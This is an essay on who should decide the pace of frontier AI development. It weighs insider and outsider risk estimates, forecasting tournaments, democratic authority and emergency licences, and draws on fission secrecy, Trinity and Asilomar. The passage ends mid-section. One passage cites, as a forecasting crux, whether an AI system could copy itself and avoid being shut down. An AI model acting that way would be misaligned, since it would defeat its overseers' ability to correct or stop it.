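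Insiders aren't always optimistic about the technology itself. Some staff at Anthropic, for example, put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A forum post, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI*, infers from what AI companies say and do that they rate the risk much lower than people who work on AI risk do, which is too simple a description of Anthropic. The incentives are more likely to affect how insiders rate their own caution. The most comfortable belief for someone at a frontier developer is that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own company is the best one to handle it.

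Insiders can even profit from talking about danger. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing AI development, days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts the call was genuine, and that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy. Insiders may exaggerate how powerful their systems are while underestimating the risk of building them, so an outsider can't correct for their bias just by assuming that everything is worse than they claim.

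This argument about motives and recruitment doesn't show how far off any insider's estimate is. Critics select themselves too, and some gain attention from alarming predictions. But the argument does affect who counts as a peer. Elga lets people take account of the circumstances of a disagreement, such as how much coffee each person has drunk, and a large shareholding is surely at least as relevant. The philosopher Alvin Goldman likewise says that a novice deciding which experts to trust can consider their interests and biases, along with their arguments, their track records, and what other experts think of them and of the question.

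### Does discussion bring people together?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at short-term prediction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The AI experts began and ended far more worried about extinction from AI than the superforecasters were, and neither group persuaded the other much.

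Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, might not be enough time for people new to the arguments. When the post appeared, the institute had already run a follow-up study that largely answers this objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31.

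| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before discussion | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after discussion | 20% | 0.12% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, but not all of that was due to discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

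The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The two sides disagreed about more basic things. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Their disagreement is very like Ann and Beth's, which may be why eight weeks of discussion did so little.

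There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show that discussion is useless in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

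Events may narrow disagreement more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 of them gave in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between them fell by about half without any organised debate. The panel is also less polarised on some questions than the earlier groups. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

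### Outside forecasters were wrong too

Independent forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, which weakens the case for deferring to them if insiders are biased. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered only 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent. For the actual outcomes on that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

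This is weaker evidence of the experts' good judgement than it looks. Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. So experts may simply expect faster progress in their own fields, which happened to be correct for AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

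Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18. This is decent evidence for giving other people's opinions a lot of weight. But combining forecasts doesn't protect against a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and even the combined forecasts did no better than extending the current trend.

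Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. The people who best predicted AI progress may therefore be no better than others at judging whether it will end in disaster, and nobody has a track record on that question.

The panel's latest survey still suggests that underestimating progress leads people to underestimate risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. On these figures, anyone who expected slow progress and now expects rapid progress should think the danger five times as great. The panel may still be too slow to adjust. In spring 2026 its experts expected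 that by the end of the year AI could do software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Insiders probably see new capabilities first, but outsiders have less reason to flatter the company, so neither group deserves simple deference. A developer that combined insiders' and outsiders' estimates would do better than one that relied only on its own staff, although the two sets of estimates might still differ widely.

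### Deciding while the disagreement lasts

People who suspend judgement about a question may still have to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. If she keeps investigating for days, she has in effect chosen not to operate. A developer that waits has likewise made a choice with its own risks, so humility can't mean always waiting.

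It does mean asking whether anyone would learn something by waiting. In the earlier example, the developer has a 10 per cent limit and the experts put the risk at 2 and 30 per cent. If the benefit of going ahead is worth 10 points of risk, then at a combined risk of 16 per cent, going ahead is worth −6 points, so the developer shouldn't do it. At 8.6 per cent, it is worth about 1.4 points, so the developer should.

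Suppose a test could show which expert was right. If the risk was 2 per cent, the developer would go ahead and gain 8 points, and if it was 30 per cent, the developer would stop and lose nothing. Someone who starts at 16 per cent considers the two results equally likely, so waiting for the test is worth 4 points. Someone who starts at 8.6 per cent gives the bad result a 23 per cent chance, so waiting is worth about 6.1 points, or 4.7 more than going ahead at once. The two people would disagree about what to do without the test, but both should wait for it if the delay loses them less than 4 points.

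The catch is that decisive tests are rare, as the search for cruxes showed. A delay that produces no evidence capable of changing the decision leaves the developer with the same disagreement later on. Before it waits, a developer should therefore say what it hopes to learn and which result would make it stop. If no such test exists, it can look for steps it can take back, such as giving a small group access before a general release. Where the harm would be permanent, the insiders' own estimate shouldn't be enough, especially as several developers may be making the same decision and the most optimistic of them will go first. (Whether even an accurate estimate would give them the right to decide is a different question.)

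Insiders should also apply this humility to their reasons for hurrying. The claim that waiting is too dangerous depends on how close rivals are and how careless they would be. Insiders know less about other companies than about their own, and they have just as much to gain from believing the worst of them. A leader who is unsure whether their own system is safe should be at least as unsure that a competitor's would be worse.

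## Does knowing more give insiders the right to decide?

Even if the leaders of a frontier developer understand the risks better than anyone else and are right to train their next system, someone could still ask why the decision was theirs to make. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that someone should rule because they know best. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he thinks this leaves open who should decide.

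### From knowing to ruling

Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), using the example of extra votes for economists or college graduates. Estlund thinks it would be wrong to expect everyone to accept these people's authority, even if they do know best, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he says authority can sometimes be justified. He thinks expertise can justify it only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though the claim needn't satisfy people who are simply crazy.

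Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that if it is arrogant to do this because you know better, it is surely more arrogant to do it when you don't. He also suspected, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), that Estlund was close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan's first reply shows that majorities also need a justification, but it doesn't supply one for experts. His second has some force, because whoever decides which doubts are reasonable largely decides who may rule. But it doesn't help AI companies much, because many capable critics reject the insiders' estimates and nobody could plausibly call them all unreasonable.

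Jason Brennan, another philosopher, defends giving competent people more say. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argues that when a high-stakes decision is forced on others, reasonable and competent people must make it in a reasonable and competent way. The blog Practical Ethics illustrates this with a jury whose verdict would have no authority because it convicted a defendant for being Romanian. Brennan concludes that epistocracy, a system in which only competent citizens may vote, would be less unjust than universal suffrage, though not perfectly just.

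Brennan's principle supports the insiders less than it seems to, because it mainly rules out giving power to incompetent people. In a 2011 comment on the economics blog Econlib, he distinguishes the claim that expertise is a reason to give someone power from the claim that incompetence is a reason not to make others accept someone's power. He relies on the second claim. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2016), he says it would be wrong to force him to sail with an incompetent captain. It doesn't follow that a competent captain may take people to sea against their will.

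Brennan's principle might even disqualify the insiders. *Finding the Epistocrats* includes among the failings he sees in electorates that a majority may choose a policy out of self-interest despite the risk of serious harm to a minority. When company leaders with large shareholdings approve a dangerous system, a minority gains while the majority bears the risk. Still, Brennan gives a good reason not to hand the decision to just any elected body, since a legislature that doesn't understand AI could also impose grave risks through incompetence.

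It is also unclear what competence these decisions require. According to *Political Authority and Expertise*, political decisions often concern questions so complex that nobody has robust enough expertise. Deciding whether to train a new model, for example, means judging how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical progress, which isn't an engineering question. *Authority and Expertise* adds that even when citizens have reason to follow experts, they may have reason to follow different ones. One person may have good grounds to trust Anthropic's researchers while another has equally good grounds to trust their critics.

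### Exposing people to risk without asking them

Estlund and Brennan write mainly about people who use force, as governments do when they tax or imprison. A company that trains a model gives nobody orders, so its leaders could say they are just running a business. But the right to run a business doesn't normally include exposing strangers to a serious risk of death, and people can't opt out of a global risk.

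Plausibly, people may impose small risks on each other without consent as part of a practice that shares the risks and benefits fairly and leaves everyone better off on balance. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people use the roads, the law limits what drivers may do, and the public can change the law. A rule that always required consent would be too strict. It would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Allowing any risk with a positive expected benefit would be too lax, because a company could then endanger a few people whenever enough others gained.

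Benefits to the people at risk count in favour of going ahead, but they can vary widely from person to person. Suppose a new system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise halves each person's risk of dying from disease over the next ten years. For a 75-year-old whose risk is 40 per cent, the overall chance of dying falls to about 21 per cent. For a healthy 20-year-old, it more than doubles, from 0.6 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A company that looked only at the average gain would miss that it was making young people less safe.

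A developer still needs to ask the people its decision affects, even if the decision would benefit them. A surgeon may operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and there is no time to wait. But a developer that spends months planning a training run has time to ask, if only through some kind of representative.

The kind of risk matters as well as its size. If each of 8 billion people independently faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 will die. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together carries the same risk for each person and the same expected number of deaths. But if it happens, nobody is left to compensate the victims or change the rules, and no future generations will live. People tolerate the risks of driving partly because they can learn from accidents, so a shared risk of extinction should have to meet a much stricter standard. Some of Anthropic's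 own staff put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, which wouldn't meet even a lenient standard.

### A say for everyone affected

Many people hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is hard to apply even to ordinary decisions, because who is affected often depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. With frontier AI, the voters are easy to identify, but they include almost everyone alive, and the US Congress represents about 4 per cent of them.

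Future generations can't vote, and the decision may change which people come to exist. Someone could speak for them, as a guardian speaks for a child, but nobody could check whether that person had got their wishes right. A more modest way to respect future people is to avoid choices they couldn't reverse.

Giving people a say also can't mean giving each of them a veto. If anyone at risk could block a new system, the most pessimistic of 8 billion people would decide for the rest, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Giving each person one vote would mean that someone who will die without a new drug has no more influence than someone with little to gain or lose.

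So nobody can satisfy the principle fully, but it still helps to compare the available options. A legislature that holds open hearings leaves out most of the world, but it represents far more of the people at risk than a company's management does. (How well public deliberation works in practice is a separate matter.)

### The case for acting first

Insiders can reply that the legitimate process may produce a decision too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, whereas they now write most of the code at the big AI companies.

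Governments may also be unrepresentative or have their own reasons to race. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Trump had at least won an election, but neither leader answers to people in other countries. Insiders sometimes worry, reasonably, that special interests will capture regulators. But AI companies are among the most likely to do so, which makes this a poor reason to leave the decision with them.

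Delay could also cause deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If AI-assisted medicine would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a six-week delay in training postponed that by six weeks, about 1.15 million more people would die. That would be a terrible loss if the delay achieved nothing. But the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 7,000. A ten-year delay would have to reduce that chance by at least 1.25 percentage points. These figures count only people alive today, and they probably overstate the deaths caused by delay, since new drugs also have to go through trials, which can't simply be skipped even with a faster model.

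So the medical argument is much stronger against a long halt than against a short delay. It doesn't show that insiders should be the ones to weigh these deaths against each other.

### A licence for emergencies

People have long accepted that in an emergency someone may act first and justify it afterwards. If a fire is spreading through a town, a passer-by may pull down a house to stop it without waiting for the owner's permission. Such a licence plausibly has four conditions:

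- Necessity: waiting for permission would let the harm happen, and no milder step would prevent it.
- Proportion: the action does less harm than it prevents, and lasts no longer than the emergency.
- Disclosure: whoever acts promptly tells the people affected what they did and why.
- Review: someone independent judges the action afterwards, and can reverse it or impose a penalty.

It also matters who caused the emergency. Even an arsonist may pull down a house to stop the fire from spreading, but he still has to answer for the fire. Frontier developers all helped create the race they cite as their reason for hurrying. If the race itself is the emergency, it could last for years, so permission to keep going until it ended would be closer to permanent authority.

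A release under time pressure is a good test of these conditions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls a "defenders window", a limited time when advanced AI can help protect critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. Suppose another developer took this as a reason to publish the weights of a model that finds security holes. The deadline might be real, and waiting for a law might mean missing it. But the developer could first give access only to the people who run critical systems, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models, so publishing the weights isn't necessary. It may not be proportionate either, since attackers would get the model too. Even if the developer disclosed everything, a reviewer who judged the release to be wrong couldn't recall the weights. Limited access on the developer's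 own servers would meet all four conditions much more easily, provided somebody outside the company could end it.

Anthropic's delay does surprisingly badly on the same test. The company moved pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale research (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). This was proportionate, and Amodei disclosed the delay and his reasons. But he said no safety incident had caused it, so there was hardly an emergency. The delay also lacks independent review, since Anthropic itself will decide in January whether to extend it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

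But few people would say that Anthropic needed anyone's permission to wait. The emergency licence excuses actions that would otherwise wrong somebody, such as pulling down their house. A company that postpones its own training run normally wrongs no one, so it doesn't need the licence.

### Does restraint need the same authority?

Holding back therefore usually requires less authority than going ahead. Nobody has a right to a larger model from Anthropic by a particular date, just as patients have no right to make a particular chemist work on their disease. They may lose something if she chooses other work, but her choice gives her no authority over them.

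This is less clear when nobody else can provide the benefit. If only one developer had a system that could cure a common cancer, and it refused to let anyone use it, that would be more like refusing to throw a rope to a drowning person. The developer might have a good reason, such as a serious risk of misuse, but it would owe patients an explanation and probably an outside review.

A company can also withhold a system from the public but use it internally, which may increase the company's power. Altman warned in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). A developer that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one is not showing the kind of restraint that matters here. Anthropic, to its credit,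 also delayed full internal use of one advanced model for more testing.

If all the leading developers agreed to delay, their customers couldn't turn to a competitor. Such an agreement would make the choice for other people, so it would need more authority than one company's decision to delay. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination raise legal problems and will require government support. Altman said that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before giving the public confidence in their safety. Both can be right, since companies can share safety methods without agreeing to limit what they sell.

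The slowness of governments is also a better argument for restraint than for going ahead. Amodei used it this way in September, when he said that companies should set common standards while laws are being passed, because legislation takes time (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Legislators can still choose differently after a developer takes precautions the law doesn't require, but they may not be able to if it has already built something irreversible.

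### Who should set the pace?

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* stated that the pace of AI should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The same week, Anthropic proposed that leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the two as rival approaches.

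OpenAI's blueprint would give the government little control over any particular release, though its approach sounds more democratic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but it could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, even because it was short of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded.

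OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further, suggesting an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. That proposal was for AI far more capable than today's, so the two documents don't strictly conflict. But the 2026 blueprint reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, which makes it harder to justify leaving the final decision with developers.

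OpenAI's later statements contain the same tension. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in September that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" and called for democratically accountable standards instead. Until such standards exist, OpenAI itself will judge when a risk is unacceptable. On 30 November Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. The company's statement that day proposed setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Whoever chooses the measure partly answers the question that Altman leaves to society. OpenAI concedes that people will need "some degree of judgment" to interpret such standards (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*), so it also matters who interprets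 them.

Amodei's November proposals would give outsiders more power. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, and states could mostly go further than federal law. OpenAI, by contrast, wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Amodei also says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. OpenAI also opposes blanket immunity. Liability is one way to provide the later review that an emergency licence requires, but only if the courts and the company survive the harm.

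Karpf had objected in September to letting Amodei set the pace at all. He thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and evaluators would either take similar pay from the company's own backers or eventually apply to work there. He compares this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed.

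The November proposals answer part of this objection. A regulator with the power to ban models could ban one of Anthropic's against the company's interests, and Anthropic couldn't revise a federal law on its own. But the pay problem would remain, because government evaluators would also earn much less than the people they were checking. Amodei has also had an unusual chance to write the first draft of the rules. That gives him influence but not authority, because Congress can rewrite or ignore the draft.

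*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) raises a worry about influence similar to Karpf's. Barkett closely reads two 2024 essays by AI company leaders, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds that both present advanced AI as the next stage of history rather than the result of choices by companies and investors. In both, "we" shifts between humanity and the company without any signal. People in the developing world who suffer from disease and poverty appear as beneficiaries but have no part in deciding what the future should look like.

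This is one scholar's interpretation of two essays, and Barkett doesn't claim to measure whether they persuaded anyone. Amodei's 2026 essays also differ in calling for legislation, and he argues that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. But the study identifies a weakness in the medical argument for speed. Company leaders cite the interests of sick people as a reason to proceed, although sick people could speak for themselves and might disagree about how much risk to accept.

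Some elected politicians reject the focus on pace. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, whereas Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. If Congress passed the bill, American developers would have to obey it even if they were sure it was a mistake. If Congress rejected both the ban and Amodei's proposals, developers could still slow down on their own, but they couldn't treat the vote as consent from people outside the United States to the risks of going ahead.

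## What has wider deliberation achieved when scientists and citizens tried it?

People put at risk by a technology may deserve a say in decisions about it, even if they wouldn't use that say well. But it also matters whether a wider process can reach a sensible decision while it can still affect the outcome. Physicists and biologists faced this problem long before AI companies did.

### Keeping fission secret

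In January 1939 physicists in America heard that a neutron could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews.

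When Szilard first raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and preparing for it. In March, after both had detected the new neutrons, Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the *Physical Review* held back their papers. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret. Fermi and Bohr accepted the group's decision while privately disagreeing with it, as Bostrom and colleagues later recommended.

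The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without one, so the French published their own discovery of the neutrons. A cable came at the end of March, and Joliot refused to take part.

He had several reasons. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. An American news release had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the same result, so the result no longer seemed secret.

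Columbia then gave up too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research, and the same may have happened in the Soviet Union. A single refusal had ended the agreement, even though most of the physicists Szilard approached had accepted it. Weart suggests that the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

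A second attempt succeeded in the United States a year later. In April 1940, a government committee told the physicists they could censor themselves if they liked. Around early June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council to write to journal editors. He proposed that they send him papers on fission before publication, and that authors whose papers he held back should eventually get credit, with the original date. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

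Breit needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, and he had official standing that Szilard lacked. German troops were also overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The censorship still came too late to stop a Berkeley paper, published on 15 June, that described the first step towards making plutonium.

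### Did the secrecy matter?

The best-known argument for this secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few, and the head of his department persuaded him not to publish. German physicists later measured much higher absorption and turned instead to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war.

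Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) make this look less likely in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The German graphite really was unsuitable, because its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 parts per million for the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. The Americans owed much of this advantage to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for making steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated the sample but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon in quantity.

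The Germans would also have learned little from Fermi's secret figure, because it matched what Werner Heisenberg had predicted for their army in December 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it partly by mistake. If it had been published, the Germans might have trusted their own discouraging measurement less, but they would still have lacked better coke. The historian Mark Walker, as summarised in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, argues more broadly that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists didn't expect a bomb in time for the war.

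The secrecy may still have been useful. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner hadn't realised this. Nobody knows what German physicists would have done with it. But the secrecy also kept Fermi's result from British physicists, who went on regarding carbon as a poor choice.

### A private judgement about the atmosphere

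In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which would kill everyone if it spread. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the train to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At the first test, in July 1945, Bethe worried only that the bomb might fizzle.

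Bethe correctly reasoned that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could produce it, but he was relying on theory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that more experiments were necessary. When the test took place, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and an accelerator built for such measurements began work only in the 1950s. Its measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than the theorists had assumed. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a later hydrogen bomb would be, because it required extrapolating further from known facts.

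In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan's version of the interview gives one in three million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any calculation could have produced such a number, and Bethe thought Compton had made it up. But Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he probably did consider a risk of that size just about acceptable. Compton seems to have chosen this limit without asking any of the 2.3 billion or so people then alive. For them, a three in a million chance comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

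The case for leaving the matter to him is that the war was urgent, the subject was secret and few outsiders could have checked the physics. Compton had used similar reasoning in 1942, when he let Fermi start the first reactor at the University of Chicago without telling the university's president, whom he expected to refuse. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law review article that discusses this episode, compares scientists who assess their own experiments to a judge who must step aside, even if he is honest, because he owns part of a company in the case.

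Scientists have made poor judgements of this kind even without wartime pressure. Before an American particle collider began work in 2000, physicists reviewed the remote possibility that it would create a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss this, but they also argued from the survival of the Moon, and their first draft described an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent understands that the government had already authorised the experiments partly on the basis of that draft. He proposes agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well before the experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it.

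### The Franck Report

Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the project, but by June 1945 Germany had surrendered. On 11 June seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wrote as a "small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that everyone else was unaware of. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. They argued that using it on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for a treaty against nuclear weapons. They expected a rival to need three or four years to overcome America's head start.

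Five days later, four senior scientists gave the opposite advice. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems, much as Franck's group had. So the two groups of insiders disagreed despite having very similar technical knowledge, because that knowledge couldn't settle the question.

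On 21 June the Interim Committee, a group of eight mostly senior officials, concluded that the United States should use the bomb without warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the committee nor the scientific panel seriously considered the memorandum's ideas on international control. The committee had already recommended using the bomb, and historians aren't sure that its chairman, Henry Stimson, ever saw the memorandum. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the memorandum, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

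In July the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in secret. Daniels (1945) reported the counts to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Preferred course | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender | 26% |
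| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 2% |

Eighty-five per cent of respondents seem to have wanted some alternative to immediate full use, but the most popular option didn't define "military demonstration", so somebody could have chosen it while imagining an attack on a naval base or even a town. The same month, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to the President. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

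The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, so Franck and colleagues forecast the timing well. That doesn't prove that a demonstration would have led to a treaty or to Japan's surrender. Their appeal failed partly because it came too late. They also asked for a decision that reflected the views of the public and of other nations, but secrecy laws prevented them from informing either.

### Biologists call a halt

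In July 1974 a group of American biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium with new genes might escape and spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write rules, and called for an international meeting.

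Laboratories were competing hard in this field, but as far as anyone knows they respected the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those that seemed riskier, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, nearly two years after the call for a halt.

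This is the most successful case of scientists restraining themselves, and it had advantages that AI lacks. The labs competed for discoveries and reputation, not for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Many also depended on the same funder, which could make a voluntary pause a condition of funding.

Critics objected that the biologists had decided which questions mattered. At Asilomar, the biologists discussed how to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and mostly left aside biological weapons and whether anyone should alter human genes. They were also judging the safety of work they wanted to do themselves. Restricting the agenda probably helped them agree within four days, but it meant the public had no say on the larger questions.

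### A city reviews the research

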